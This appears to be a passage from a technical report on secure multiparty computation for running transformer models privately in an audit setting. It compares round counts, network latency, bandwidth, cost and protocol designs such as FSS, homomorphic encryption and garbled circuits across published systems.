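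## How many rounds does one transformer layer take?

In one transformer layer, the parties compute eight matrix products, a softmax, two normalisations and a GELU. Nearly every step needs the result of the one before, so the rounds add up. Published counts range from 7 rounds to more than a hundred, partly because the systems differ and partly because researchers count rounds differently.

### Matrix products

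The queries, keys and values all come from the same input, so the parties can compute those three products in one round. They compute the other five one after another: two inside attention, one with an output matrix that merges the parallel copies of attention, and two in the feed-forward network. With Beaver triples, this takes six rounds per layer, or 0.42 seconds at a round-trip time (RTT) of 70 milliseconds, if each party truncates locally. Exact truncation with a prefix adder adds 8 rounds per truncation, for a total of 54. Exact truncation with function secret sharing (FSS) can add as little as one round per truncation, for a total of 12.

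Many systems instead compute these products with homomorphic encryption, which lets one party compute on numbers the other has encrypted without being able to read them. *BumbleBee* (Lu, Huang and colleagues) describes a two-party system in which the model's owner keeps its weights in plain form. The other party encrypts its share of the layer's input and sends it to the owner. The owner adds its own share, multiplies by the weights, subtracts a random mask and sends the result back for decryption. The mask and the decrypted result are then shares of the product. This takes one full RTT and a lot of computation. The products inside attention, where neither party knows either matrix, require two such exchanges, one for each cross term.

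*Nimbus* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) removes one of the two messages. The owner sends its encrypted weights once, during set-up, and the other party stores them. For each product, that party multiplies the encrypted weights by its own share, masks the result and sends it to the owner, so the parties wait only half an RTT. In an audit, the auditor would have to store an encrypted copy of the whole model.

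### Softmax

If M is the largest of the scores, softmax turns the score xᵢ into

exp(xᵢ − M) ÷ (exp(x₁ − M) + exp(x₂ − M) + …).

Subtracting M divides the numerator and denominator by the same number, so the result does not change, but the numbers stay in range. Kei and Chow explain in *SHAFT*, a system for running transformers on secret-shared data, that the exponential overflows easily on large scores and the division overflows when the sum is close to zero. After the subtraction, every exponential lies between 0 and 1, and the sum of m of them lies between 1 and m.

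Finding the maximum of 128 scores takes 56 rounds with a prefix adder, as calculated above. Each doubling of the text's length adds a level to the tournament, which takes 8 more rounds. A text of 100,000 tokens would need 17 levels, or 136 rounds.

For the exponential, Lu and colleagues use the approximation

exp(x) ≈ (1 + x/2ⁿ)^(2ⁿ), with n = 6.

The parties divide x by 64, add 1, and raise the result to the 64th power by squaring it six times. For x = −2 they start from 1 − 2/64 = 0.96875, and the squarings give

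0.9385 → 0.8807 → 0.7757 → 0.6017 → 0.3621 → 0.1311.

The exact value is 0.1353. Each squaring needs the previous result, so the parties must do the six squarings one after another, which takes at least six rounds. A squaring has only one cross term to compute, 2x₀x₁, so Lu and colleagues can do it with half the work of an ordinary multiplication, but the parties wait just as long. If each squaring also needs an exact truncation with a prefix adder, the total rises to 54 rounds.

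The error after n squarings is approximately x²·exp(x)/2ⁿ⁺¹, so each additional squaring halves it. CrypTen, which SHAFT builds on, uses eight squarings. That would reduce the error at x = −2 from 0.0043 to about 0.0011.

The approximation fails for very negative inputs. When x is below −128, 1 + x/64 is less than −1, and repeated squaring makes it very large. Lu and colleagues set the result to zero when x is below about −13, where the true exponential is too small to represent with their 18 binary digits of precision. This takes a comparison, which the parties can run during the squarings, and one more round to apply its result.

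Adding up the exponentials takes no rounds. To divide by the sum s, the parties usually compute 1/s with Newton's method, which starts from a guess y and repeatedly replaces it with 2y − s·y². If s = 2 and the guess is 0.3, the next values are 0.42, 0.4872 and 0.4997. Each step takes two rounds, because the parties must square y before they can multiply by s. They then multiply every exponential by 1/s in one more round.

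Kei and Chow count 116 rounds for CrypTen's softmax on 128 scores, or 8.1 seconds at 70 milliseconds per round. The exponential takes 8 and the reciprocal 28, which leaves 80 for the maximum.

### Normalisation and GELU

In normalisation, each party can compute its share of the vector's mean without communicating. To divide by the standard deviation, the parties need the inverse square root of the hidden variance v. Computing v takes one round, because they must square every entry. They can then use Newton's method again to find the inverse square root, replacing the guess y with 1.5y − 0.5·v·y³ at each step. Each step takes two rounds, because the parties can compute y² and v·y at the same time and multiply the results in the next round.

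Kei and Chow compute an exponential in 8 rounds to get a good first guess, then run five such steps, for a total of 18 rounds. The parties then multiply the vector by the result and by the normalisation's secret weights. One normalisation therefore takes at least 21 rounds, and the two in a layer take at least 42.

GELU has no exact formula in additions and multiplications, so every system approximates it. Lu and colleagues divide it into four pieces, with breaks at −5, −1.97 and 3. They approximate the lowest piece by 0, the highest by x, and the two between by polynomials of degree 3 and 6. The parties compute x², then x³ and x⁴ together, then x⁶, which takes three rounds if truncation is local. Meanwhile, they compare x with all three breaks at once, and then select the right piece without revealing which it is. With a prefix adder, the comparison and selection would take 8 rounds. The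 two polynomials have nearly equal values around −1.97, so the parties can ignore the lowest bits in the comparison and accept an occasional wrong choice.

Kei and Chow start from ReLU, the function that sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones alone. GELU differs from ReLU by a small correction that depends only on the size of x and almost vanishes beyond 4. They approximate the correction with a sum of eight sine waves. The parties can compute a hidden sine in one round by opening x − r for a random r, because

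sin(x) = sin(x − r)·cos(r) + cos(x − r)·sin(r),

and they can hold shares of sin(r) and cos(r) in advance. The whole GELU takes 19 rounds: 9 for ReLU, 8 to check whether x is within 4 of zero, and one each for the sines and the final multiplication. Its largest error is 0.0046, against 0.0094 for the polynomial used in BOLT, another system for secure inference.

LLaMA models use SiLU instead of GELU. It has a similar shape, and Kei and Chow approximate it in the same way, with 12 sine waves over a range twice as wide. LLaMA's feed-forward network also multiplies the result by another matrix product. The parties can compute that product alongside the first one, so the extra multiplication adds only one round.

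### Why published counts disagree

*EncFormer* counts 18 rounds per layer for BOLT, 30 for BLB and 7 for its own system. All three combine homomorphic encryption for matrix products with secret sharing for nonlinear layers. By contrast, Li, Guan and colleagues (2025) write in *An Efficient Private GPT Never Autoregressively Decodes* that nonlinear protocols need "more than a hundred rounds".

SHAFT is a useful comparison because it also computes matrix products on secret shares, so it uses no homomorphic encryption. Its softmax takes 41 rounds, and Kei and Chow report that softmax accounts for 33 to 34% of all rounds in the models they tested. This implies about 122 rounds per layer. Normalisation accounts for another 43 to 45%, or about 54 rounds.

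| System | Softmax | Both normalisations | GELU | Matrix products | Total | Waiting at 70 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EncFormer | 3 | 0 | 4 | not counted | 7 | 0.5 s |
| BOLT | 6 | 8 | 4 | not counted | 18 | 1.3 s |
| BLB | 18 | 8 | 4 | not counted | 30 | 2.1 s |
| SHAFT | 41 | about 54 | 19 | about 8 | about 122 | 8.5 s |

Much of the gap comes from counting a whole comparison as one round. *EncFormer* gives BOLT's softmax 6 rounds because a tournament among 64 scores has 6 levels. Even FSS needs two rounds per level, and the count includes no rounds for the exponential or the reciprocal. The figure for BLB assumes 128 scores and is more complete. It includes 7 levels for the maximum and 6 squarings, which leaves 5 rounds for a comparison, a selection, the reciprocal and the scaling.

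Those 18 rounds for softmax become 93 when expanded, even with local truncation. With a prefix adder, the maximum takes 56 rounds. The clipping comparison takes 7, during which the parties can also finish the squarings, and the selection takes 1. CrypTen's reciprocal takes 28, and the final multiplication takes 1.

The two papers also give different round counts for BOLT's GELU. *EncFormer* counts 4, while Kei and Chow count 20 when they build BOLT's approximation from CrypTen's operations. The comparison takes 8 rounds, the ReLU takes 9, and three multiplications take one each. Counting the comparison and the ReLU as one round each would reduce the total to 5.

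Homomorphic encryption explains another part of the gap. In EncFormer, the parties evaluate GELU's polynomials under encryption and use secret-sharing rounds only to select the right piece. They also convert values from ciphertexts to shares before each nonlinear step and back afterwards, four times per layer. Each pair of conversions needs at least one message in each direction, so the conversions add at least four round trips per layer. The total of 7 excludes these round trips and the rounds for truncation, which EncFormer does interactively after each multiplication.

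Li, Guan and colleagues use yet another definition of a round, a one-way delay, so a hundred of their rounds may amount to only 50 round trips. In their tests with four input tokens, one layer of the 7-billion-parameter model Vicuna-7B took 7.1 seconds at a one-way delay of 10 milliseconds and 20.3 seconds at 40 milliseconds. If the longer delay caused all of the difference, the layer took about 440 one-way delays, or 220 round trips. This is a rough upper limit, because the slower network also had less bandwidth. These runs used BumbleBee's nonlinear protocols, and BLB uses BumbleBee's softmax, so *EncFormer*'s count of 30 rounds for BLB is probably several times too low as a guide to waiting time.

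About 120 rounds per layer is therefore a more realistic estimate for a system that keeps the original model and truncates locally. At 70 milliseconds per round, a 12-layer model would need about 1,460 rounds per pass, which adds 102 seconds of waiting. A 32-layer model such as Vicuna-7B would need about 3,900 rounds per token, which adds four and a half minutes.

### Trading accuracy for rounds

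SHAFT's softmax avoids finding the maximum altogether. Kei and Chow use an earlier method that treats softmax as the end point of a gradual process. All m fractions start at 1/m, and the parties then update them t times:

new yᵢ = yᵢ + (xᵢ − average)·yᵢ/t,

where the average is that of all the scores, weighted by the current fractions. Scores above the average gain weight and those below lose it. Suppose there are two scores, 1 and 0, and t = 16. The first fraction grows from 0.5 to 0.516 after one step and to 0.733 after sixteen, while the exact softmax gives 0.731.

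Each step takes two rounds however many scores there are. But the method is reliable only if the highest and lowest scores differ by at most t. Without a known limit on the scores, t would have to be at least 128, which means at least 256 rounds. Kei and Chow instead clip every score to the range from −4 to 12, so t = 16 is enough. The clipping takes 9 rounds and the steps take 32, for a total of 41. At 128 scores, this is about a third of CrypTen's 116 rounds, but it takes 1.3 times as much data.

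The saving grows with the length of the text, but the risk of error might grow too. If two scores are 20 and 13, exact softmax gives the first about 99.9% of their combined weight, while clipping turns both into 12 and splits the weight equally. Kei and Chow argue that most scores are small because a word is usually closely related to only a few others. BERT-Base lost little accuracy on three language tasks. Its accuracy fell from 90.8 to 90.4% on one and from 92.7 to 92.2% on another, and its correlation score on the third fell from 0.578 to 0.569. These classification tasks need only a single pass, but in a long answer, one different token changes the input to every later step.

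SHAFT's round count also depends on local truncation. Kei and Chow consider CrypTen's two-party version of it secure, but Gupta and colleagues reject local truncation, as described above. Adding one round of truncation after each of the 32 multiplications would raise SHAFT's softmax from 41 rounds to 73.

EncFormer changes the model more drastically. It replaces softmax with (x + c)⁵/R, where c and R are fixed public numbers. The parties compute the square, the fourth power and the fifth power in three successive multiplications. They don't need to compute a maximum, exponential or reciprocal, but because R is fixed, the fractions may no longer add up to one. Normalisation also divides by a fixed number instead of the actual standard deviation. Each party can do this alone, so the table shows zero rounds. The protocol treats the normalisation's weights as public, and hiding them would add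 a round to each normalisation.

*EncFormer* reports accuracy close to the original model's on three language tasks. Kei and Chow cite a rougher replacement in MPCFormer, which uses a square instead of the exponential and loses more than 5% accuracy. Developers often compensate by retraining the modified model on the original's outputs, but then the auditor is testing a different model from the one the lab intends to release. The lab could run both models on public questions to show that they behave alike, but they could still differ on the secret ones.

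Li, Yang and colleagues are more cautious. They observe that the inputs to GELU and the exponential follow regular patterns, and they fit their polynomials most closely where inputs are common. This allows lower-degree polynomials, which need fewer successive multiplications, with an average accuracy loss of 0.08%. The fit is worst on rare inputs, and questions about weapons or cyberattacks may produce more of these than the ordinary text used for fitting. An auditor would therefore want to check the approximation on such questions.

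### Mixture-of-experts layers

Many very large models use a mixture-of-experts design. Each layer has several feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small gate network picks one or a few of them for each token. This lets the model have far more weights without much more computation per token.

The choice of expert depends on the token, so the parties must keep it hidden. *SecMoE* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that if the model's owner sees which weights it is using, it learns something about each token of the input. Computing every expert and keeping only the right result hides the choice, but loses the savings from running only some of them. The experts can run in parallel, so computing them all requires more data and computation but no additional rounds.

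SecMoE selects the weights first and then computes a single expert:

1. The parties find the gate's highest score and turn its position into a hidden list of zeros with a single 1. With four experts, choosing the third gives (0, 0, 1, 0).
2. The input's owner encrypts its share of this list and sends it over. The model's owner adds its own share, so it now holds an encrypted 0 or 1 for each expert.
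3. The model's owner multiplies each expert's weights by the matching encrypted number and adds up the results. Only the chosen expert's weights remain, in encrypted form, and the owner cannot tell which expert they belong to.
4. The parties multiply the encrypted weights by the encrypted input, convert the result to shares, compute GELU, and repeat the process for the expert's last matrix.

The same idea reduces the work in GELU. Shen and colleagues approximate the curve with six pieces, each quadratic or simpler. The parties select the right coefficients before evaluating anything, so they compute one quadratic instead of several polynomials. Between −1 and 1, for example, the approximation is roughly 0.005 + 0.5x + 0.348x². At x = 0.5 it gives 0.342, compared with the exact value of 0.346.

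SecMoE took 3.7 minutes and sent 0.82 gigabytes to run a small test model with 128 experts per layer. BumbleBee, which computes every expert, took 13.9 minutes and sent 5.8 gigabytes. On Switch-Base, a model with 7 billion parameters and 128 experts, SecMoE took 14.7 minutes and BumbleBee took 34.9. SecMoE's traffic on the small model hardly changed between 32 and 128 experts, but its computation grows with the number of experts because the model's owner has to multiply every expert's weights by an encrypted number. On a local network, SecMoE took 7.4 minutes to run Switch-Base with 32 experts and 12.1 minutes with 128.

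These tests were easier than an audit would be. The "WAN" had a latency of only 4 milliseconds, the input was eight tokens long, and the gate selected one expert per token. At 70 milliseconds, each round would take more than 17 times as long. Different tokens also need different experts, so the owner has to combine the weights again for each token of a long question.

Choosing the expert adds more rounds. Finding the highest of 128 gate scores takes 56 rounds, as it does in softmax, which is nearly half as many as SHAFT's entire layer takes. If the gate selects several experts, the parties could instead compare all pairs of scores at once and keep the experts that win enough comparisons. This would take about 15 rounds however many experts the gate selects, and the comparisons would require sending about 0.8 megabytes per token.

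### Choosing the next token

After the last layer, the model scores every token in its vocabulary, which has 32,000 entries in Vicuna-7B. The approach that takes the fewest rounds is to reveal the resulting probabilities to the party that asked the question and let it pick the token. Li, Guan and colleagues do this because they treat the probabilities as part of the output. In an audit, this would expose some of the model's dimensions, as noted earlier.

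To hide the probabilities, the parties would have to choose the token under secret sharing. Always choosing the highest-scoring token requires a tournament with 15 levels. The tournament takes 30 rounds with FSS or 120 with a prefix adder, and 120 is about as many as one more SHAFT layer. In a 32-layer model, even the slower version adds only about 3% to the rounds for each token.

Models usually pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, but this need not take longer than picking the highest-scoring token. If the parties add random noise from a Gumbel distribution to every score and pick the token with the highest total, they pick each token with exactly its softmax probability. They can therefore skip the final softmax, and because a dealer can prepare the noise in advance, they still need only one tournament.

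The model then needs the chosen token as a vector. If the auditor sees the token, it can share a list of zeros with a 1 at the token's position, and the parties multiply this list by the secret lookup table in one round. If the token is hidden from both sides, Kei and Chow's method takes one more round. The parties hold shares of a random position r and of a list with its 1 at that position. They open the difference between the token's number and r, and each rotates its share of the list by that amount. For example, counting from zero, if r = 1 and the token's number is 3, rotating both shares two places to the right turns the shared list from (0, 1, 0, 0) into (0, 0, 0, 1).

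## How long does secure inference take over a wide-area network?

Over a link with a 70-millisecond round trip, one pass through BERT-Base takes half a minute to four minutes, depending on the protocol and the bandwidth. On a local network, the same pass takes one to eight seconds. These figures come from Huang and colleagues, who compared three kinds of secure inference on the same hardware.

Das and colleagues checked all 1,891 pairs among their 62 systems and found only one with directly comparable results. The systems in the other pairs differ in what they keep secret, what network they assume, or whether their results include the preparation.

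In binary-conversion MPC, the parties multiply matrices on arithmetic shares and switch to binary shares for comparisons. Huang and colleagues tested this with an optimised version of CrypTen. They tested function secret sharing (FSS) with Sigma for language models and a related system, Orca, for image models. They also tested fully homomorphic encryption (FHE), in which the lab would run the whole model, not just the matrix products, on the auditor's encrypted question. FHE needs only one exchange, so the network hardly matters, but it takes far more computation.

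In the study, both MPC parties ran on one machine, each with its own resources, while the researchers recorded the number of rounds and the size of the messages. From these, they calculated how long the same exchanges would take on five networks. This makes the networks easy to compare but leaves out congestion, lost packets and fluctuating delays.

### One input at a time

The table gives the times for BERT-Base with a single input of 128 tokens.

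| Network | RTT | Bandwidth | Binary conversion, online | With preparation | FSS, online | With preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast LAN | 0.02 ms | 50 GB/s | 5.2 s | 5.3 s | 1.3 s | 5.9 s |
| Slow LAN | 0.02 ms | 1 GB/s | 8.2 s | 9.1 s | 2.3 s | 24 s |
| Fast WAN | 70 ms | 50 GB/s | 182 s | 183 s | 33 s | 38 s |
| Medium WAN | 70 ms | 1 GB/s | 186 s | 187 s | 34 s | 55 s |
| Slow WAN | 70 ms | 70 MB/s | 232 s | 243 s | 47 s | 301 s |

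The fast LAN and the fast WAN have the same bandwidth and differ only in round-trip time (RTT). The longer RTT adds 177 seconds to binary-conversion MPC. Dividing this by 70 milliseconds gives about 2,500 rounds, or 210 for each of BERT-Base's 12 layers. FSS slows down by 32 seconds, or about 450 rounds (38 per layer). On the fast WAN, both methods spend at least 96% of their time waiting.

The times for BERT-Tiny, which has two layers and 1/25 as many weights as BERT-Base, imply about 455 rounds with binary conversion and 76 with FSS. Each of BERT-Base's ten additional layers therefore adds about 207 rounds with binary conversion and 38 with FSS. The number of rounds depends on the number of layers and hardly at all on their size.

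The figure of 210 is also close to the estimate from the previous section's counts, which is that SHAFT would take about 197 rounds per layer with CrypTen's softmax in place of its own. The match may be partly luck. Huang and colleagues attribute less than 20% of the overhead of a single input to finding the maximum in softmax, which would be at most 42 rounds per layer, while Kei and Chow's count for CrypTen leaves 80 for that step.

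The extra time on the slow WAN shows roughly how much data the parties send. Binary conversion takes 50 seconds longer than on the fast WAN, enough to send about 3.5 gigabytes at 70 megabytes per second. FSS takes 14 seconds longer, enough to send about one gigabyte. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) reports a similar measurement of 1.06 gigabytes for Sigma on the same model and input length.

The two studies agree less well on the number of rounds. Ma and colleagues project that Sigma takes 7.1 seconds longer on a WAN with 4 milliseconds of latency and 400 megabytes per second than on their LAN, with 0.5 milliseconds and one gigabyte per second. The lower bandwidth explains 1.6 seconds of the difference, and the other 5.5 seconds correspond to incurring the extra 3.5 milliseconds of latency about 1,600 times. If each of those delays were a full round, Sigma would wait almost two minutes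 at 70 milliseconds of latency instead of half a minute. Ma and colleagues may have counted messages that could travel together as separate delays. Both studies calculated their network times, so only a run over a real long-distance link could settle which is closer.

For a single input, FHE takes an estimated 149 seconds on any of these networks. It is faster than binary conversion on all three WANs, but slower than FSS unless the FSS keys also have to cross the slow WAN. The estimate is rough because the largest matrix product did not fit in the graphics card's memory, and the researchers scaled up the time of a smaller one instead. The FHE system replaces the maximum in softmax with a constant, which reduces BERT-Base's accuracy by 0.2 to 0.4%.

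### Distances between real data centres

*Federated Inference* (Seo, Catak and colleagues, 2026) ran CrypTen between Amazon data centres in different countries. Three parties jointly ran LeNet and ResNet-18, two image-recognition networks, on one image at a time. The last column of the table shows how much longer each run took than the run within a single data-centre zone, divided by the extra delay on the slowest link.

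| Location of the parties | Longest RTT | LeNet | ResNet-18 | Implied round trips for ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One zone in Stockholm | 0.2 ms | 0.3 s | 6.2 s | – |
| London, Paris, Stockholm | 32 ms | 9.1 s | 44 s | 1,190 |
| Seoul, Stockholm | about 250 ms | 73 s | 310 s | 1,220 |
| South Africa, Sweden, South Korea | 295 ms | 84 s | 366 s | 1,220 |

The implied number of round trips stays almost the same even though the RTT grows ninefold and the bandwidth falls from at least 0.9 gigabits per second to about a tenth of that. For LeNet, the number is also steady, at around 280. Waiting for round trips therefore accounts for nearly all the extra time, and multiplying rounds by the RTT, as Huang and colleagues did, is a good predictor of how long real runs take.

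The software also makes a large difference. ResNet-18 took about 1,200 round trips here, while the times Huang and colleagues report for the much deeper ResNet-50 imply only about 500. They used an optimised version of CrypTen with two parties and replaced a step that finds maxima with one that takes averages, which needs no comparisons. An auditor who used standard software might wait considerably longer than the best published times.

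Seo and colleagues also combined three models' predictions for the same image. Between Seoul and Stockholm, this took 933 seconds, three times the 310 seconds for one model. The parties seem to have run the models one after another, so the models did not share any communication rounds.

Buying more bandwidth cannot reduce the RTT below a physical minimum. Light travels through glass fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so every 100 kilometres of distance adds at least one millisecond to the round trip. The minimum is about 56 milliseconds between London and New York (5,600 kilometres) and 86 between London and San Francisco (8,600 kilometres). Seoul and Stockholm are about 7,400 kilometres apart, so their minimum is 74 milliseconds, less than a third of the measured 250. The measured RTT is higher because cables do not follow the shortest path over the Earth's surface, and the equipment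 along the way adds delay.

A 70-millisecond WAN is therefore realistic for a lab in New York and an auditor in London, but too optimistic if the lab is in San Francisco. At 86 milliseconds, BERT-Base's rounds would take at least 217 seconds with binary conversion and 39 seconds with FSS. At 250 milliseconds, they would take over ten minutes with binary conversion and just under two minutes with FSS.

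Faster chips will not reduce this waiting. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that long-distance delays have improved much more slowly than computing. This favours FHE, which spends its time computing, but they project that FHE would still struggle to match the online phase of FSS even if computation sped up 100 times more than communication. In tests they cite, FHE on eight of Nvidia's B200 chips processed fewer BERT-Base inputs per second than FSS would on their fast WAN with a single, much older chip per party.

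### Batching: from waiting to sending

Inputs in a batch share communication rounds, so running 128 at once on the fast WAN increased BERT-Base's throughput 51-fold with binary conversion and 25-fold with FSS. FSS gains less because it has fewer rounds to share.

Batching also greatly reduces the slowdown caused by distance. Across four models, binary conversion for a single input was 35 to 424 times slower on the fast WAN than on the fast LAN. With a batch of 128 inputs, it was 1.34 to 5.58 times slower, and the figure for BERT-Base was 1.7.

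These ratios assume a link of 50 gigabytes per second, comparable to the fastest that Amazon sells. On slower links, sending the data takes most of the time. The next table estimates how long each part of the work takes with binary conversion, using the 2,500 rounds and 3.5 gigabytes per input derived above. The last column comes from the published throughput, so the rows for 128 inputs provide a check on the estimates.

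| Inputs | Network | Waiting | Sending | Computing | Estimated total | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fast WAN | 177 s | 0.1 s | 5 s | 182 s | 182 s |
| 1 | Slow WAN | 177 s | 50 s | 5 s | 232 s | 232 s |
| 128 | Fast WAN | 177 s | 9 s | 250 s | 436 s | 441 s |
| 128 | Medium WAN | 177 s | 450 s | 250 s | 877 s | 853 s |
| 128 | Slow WAN | 177 s | 6,400 s | 250 s | 6,827 s | about 6,400 s |

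Raising the bandwidth 700-fold cuts the run time by only 22% with one input, but makes the run about 15 times as fast with 128. Sending the data takes longer than waiting for communication rounds once there are four inputs on the slow WAN, or about 50 on the medium one. On the fast WAN, this would happen only at about 2,500 inputs, but computation starts to take longer than waiting at around 90.

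Bandwidth would limit the speed of a thousand-question audit on most links, at least for a model that needs only one pass per question. For BERT-Base, network latency would add three minutes in total, but sending 3.5 terabytes would take 14 hours at 70 megabytes per second, or about an hour at one gigabyte per second.

For a single input on the fast WAN, FSS is 5.5 times as fast as binary conversion in the online phase, which is nearly the ratio of their round counts. For 128 inputs on the slow WAN, it is only about 3.5 times as fast, which is the ratio of the data they send.

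Longer questions make a run more bandwidth-bound, because the data sent for the attention scores grows with the square of the question's length. Ma and colleagues measured 1.06 gigabytes for Sigma with 128 tokens and 8.55 gigabytes with 512. At 70 megabytes per second, sending these amounts would take 15 and 122 seconds. The number of rounds grows much less. Finding the largest of 512 scores instead of 128 takes two more levels of the tournament, which adds 48 rounds over 12 layers, or 3.4 seconds at 70 milliseconds per round.

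### Preparation, money and energy

The online times for FSS exclude the time needed to deliver its keys. On the slow WAN, preparation adds 254 seconds for a single BERT-Base input, which is enough time to send about 18 gigabytes. Ma and colleagues measured a key size of 18.1 gigabytes for the same system. With preparation included, FSS takes 301 seconds and binary conversion takes 243, so FSS is slower overall despite being faster online.

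Batching doesn't reduce the number of keys FSS needs per input, because every input needs its own. A batch of 128 would need 2.3 terabytes of keys, which would take about nine hours to send over the slow WAN. When Huang and colleagues included preparation time, FSS processed 0.003 inputs per second on that network, compared with 0.017 for binary conversion and 0.007 for FHE.

An auditor could avoid some of this delay by having the keys delivered before the test, since it knows in advance roughly how many questions it will ask. In an online service, queries arrive unpredictably. Huang and colleagues simulated such a service running the small image model ResNet-20 on the slow WAN and found that throughput fell from about 6 queries per second to 0.4 once the stored keys ran out. Slow storage can also limit throughput. Reading BERT-Base's keys from a disk at one gigabyte per second reduced throughput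 on the medium WAN to 12% of the online rate, although drives that read ten gigabytes per second removed nearly all of this loss.

The amount of data also determines most of the monetary cost of MPC. On fast links, Amazon charged $0.02 per gigabyte, so the data for one BERT-Base input would cost about 7 cents with binary conversion. FSS would cost about 38 cents, including 36 cents for delivering keys. FHE sends little data but would cost about 15 cents, because it needs 149 seconds on a machine that costs about $0.001 per second. Huang and colleagues likewise found that binary conversion is often cheaper than FSS and sometimes cheaper than FHE.

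Fast links are also billed by the second, so time spent waiting adds to the cost. At $0.0236 per second, running a single input with binary conversion over the fast WAN would cost $4.30 in connection fees. In a batch of 128, the fees would be about 8 cents per input.

Waiting uses less energy than computing, because the graphics card draws 250 watts under heavy load and only 6 when idle. Binary conversion consistently used the least energy of the three methods, even though it has the most rounds. FHE used the most in nearly every setting, but on the slow WAN, transferring the FSS keys used more. The rest of the machine still draws power while it waits. For the smaller models, waiting accounted for up to nearly half of binary conversion's energy use, even with 128 inputs per batch. These totals exclude the energy used by the long-distance network, which the researchers put at roughly 850 joules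 per gigabyte.

### The largest language models so far

The first secure runs of a text-generating model with billions of weights used Meta's LLaMA-7B, released in 2023. BumbleBee, by Lu and colleagues, took 8 minutes and sent 6.3 gigabytes to produce one token from an eight-token input. It ran on two servers without graphics cards, connected by a LAN with a bandwidth of 1 gigabit per second and a round-trip time of 0.5 milliseconds. Multiplying by the model's weight matrices took more than five of the eight minutes.

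*PUMA* (Dong, Lu et al., 2025) reduced this to 200 seconds and 1.8 gigabytes by adding a third party. It splits every number into three pieces and gives each party two of them. To multiply, each party combines its pieces and sends one message, without homomorphic encryption. But any two parties could together recover every secret, so an audit would need a third organisation that both the lab and the auditor trust not to collude with the other side.

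PUMA produced two tokens in 365 seconds, and the second took almost as long as the first. Its output matched the ordinary model's for more than 20 consecutive tokens, without any retraining.

Neither LLaMA-7B result includes long-distance network delay. PUMA's three servers had an RTT of 0.15 milliseconds and a bandwidth of 20 gigabits per second, enough to send 1.8 gigabytes in less than a second. PUMA and BumbleBee also tested smaller models on what they call a WAN, but with RTTs of only 10 and 4 milliseconds, respectively. BumbleBee's time for BERT-Base rose from 2.6 minutes on the LAN to 4.9 minutes on its WAN, which also had less than half the LAN's bandwidth.

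Applying the rounds per layer derived from BERT-Base to LLaMA-7B's 32 layers gives roughly 6,700 rounds per token with binary conversion and 1,200 with FSS. At 70 milliseconds per round, waiting for the network would add nearly eight minutes per token with binary conversion and about 85 seconds with FSS.

Newer systems are faster, mostly because they compute more efficiently. Ma and colleagues built on Sigma and, using one recent graphics card per party, reduced BERT-Base's online time from 1.61 to 1.15 seconds and its keys from 18.1 to 13.7 gigabytes. They also ran LLaMA-family models with 7 and 8 billion weights. Their system took 29% less time than Sigma on BERT-Base without network delay, but only 11% less on their projected 4-millisecond WAN. At 70 milliseconds, waiting would take up more of the total, so the saving would probably be smaller still unless the new system also needs fewer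 rounds.

The largest model anyone had run with standard cryptographic protection had 13 billion weights, according to Das and colleagues, who collected systems until July 2026. Sigma had already reached that size in 2024. Dong and colleagues report that Sigma needs hundreds of gigabytes of keys per query for LLaMA-7B. Sending each hundred gigabytes over the slow WAN would take 24 minutes.

The largest commercial models have more than a trillion weights, nearly a hundred times as many as the 13-billion-weight model. Das and colleagues project that with current methods, even a model with around 70 billion weights would need minutes to hours of computing per token, and terabytes of communication for its one-time set-up.

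## Can the waiting be avoided?

With function secret sharing (FSS), a secure run of LLaMA-7B would wait about 85 seconds per token at a round-trip time (RTT) of 70 milliseconds. How much of this wait can be avoided depends on whether the communication rounds come from today's protocols or from secret sharing itself.

### Are the rounds inherent?

The usual secret-sharing protocols work gate by gate, where a gate is a single addition or multiplication. The parties start each gate with shares of its inputs and end with shares of its output, which they can use in the next gate. Addition gates need no messages, but cryptographers proved in 2016 that no protocol of this kind can avoid them for multiplication gates.

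The proof for two parties is by contradiction. Suppose the lab and the auditor could turn shares of two hidden numbers into shares of the product without sending messages, using only random material from the offline phase. The lab could then pick a number x and the auditor a number y. They would split both numbers into shares, swap shares, multiply without sending messages, and swap the shares of the result, so that both learned xy and nothing more. Because they sent no messages while using the random material, they could safely reuse it for a second pair of numbers, then a third, and so on. But an earlier theorem shows that k secure multiplications need at least k times as much random material as one. Enough reuse would violate that theorem, so multiplying shares without sending messages is impossible.

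If the parties handle the gates in order, each multiplication in a chain needs its own message. The number of rounds therefore grows at least in proportion to the number of multiplications in the longest chain. Faster computers cannot change this, because the proof holds however long the parties compute. In this form, the theorem applies to additive shares, which nearly all the systems described so far use. For other kinds of sharing, it guarantees communication only for gates that perform enough computation, such as multiplying two long vectors.

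The theorem does not limit how much a single gate can do. FSS turns a whole comparison into a single gate that takes one exchange. With a large enough table prepared in advance, the parties could compute any function in one exchange, but the table doubles with every additional bit of input.

It also does not cover protocols that do not produce shares after every gate. Damgård, Nielsen and colleagues explain in *Unconditionally Secure Computation with Reduced Interaction* that efficient constant-round protocols exist if their security rests on a computational assumption, such as that nobody can break a certain cipher. Whether they exist for every efficiently computable function without such an assumption is a long-standing open problem. An audit would lose little by accepting an assumption, since FSS keys already depend on the AES cipher.

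Reducing the amount of data sent is harder. In *Communication Lower Bounds for Statistically Secure MPC, with or without Preprocessing*, Damgård, Larsen and Nielsen (2019) proved that, at every size, some computations require sending an amount of data proportional to the number of gates. Their result covers every protocol that is secure without computational assumptions, whether or not it works gate by gate.

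### Garbled circuits

Garbled circuits, which Andrew Yao devised in the 1980s, need only one round trip however deep the computation is. The parties first write the computation as a circuit of AND and XOR gates on single bits. They then proceed as follows:

1. The lab picks two random 128-bit labels for every wire in the circuit, one standing for 0 and the other for 1.
2. For each gate, the lab encrypts the correct output label under each possible pair of input labels. It sends these encrypted tables to the auditor.
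3. The lab also sends the labels for the bits of its own weights. The auditor gets the labels for the bits of its question by oblivious transfer, so the lab doesn't learn which ones it took.
4. The auditor works through the circuit. At each gate it holds one label per input, which lets it decrypt exactly one output label, but it cannot tell whether that label stands for 0 or 1.
5. The lab reveals what the labels on the final output wires mean.

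The circuit could even contain a hundred decoding steps in a row, so, unlike in any gate-by-gate protocol, the number of rounds would not grow with the length of the answer.

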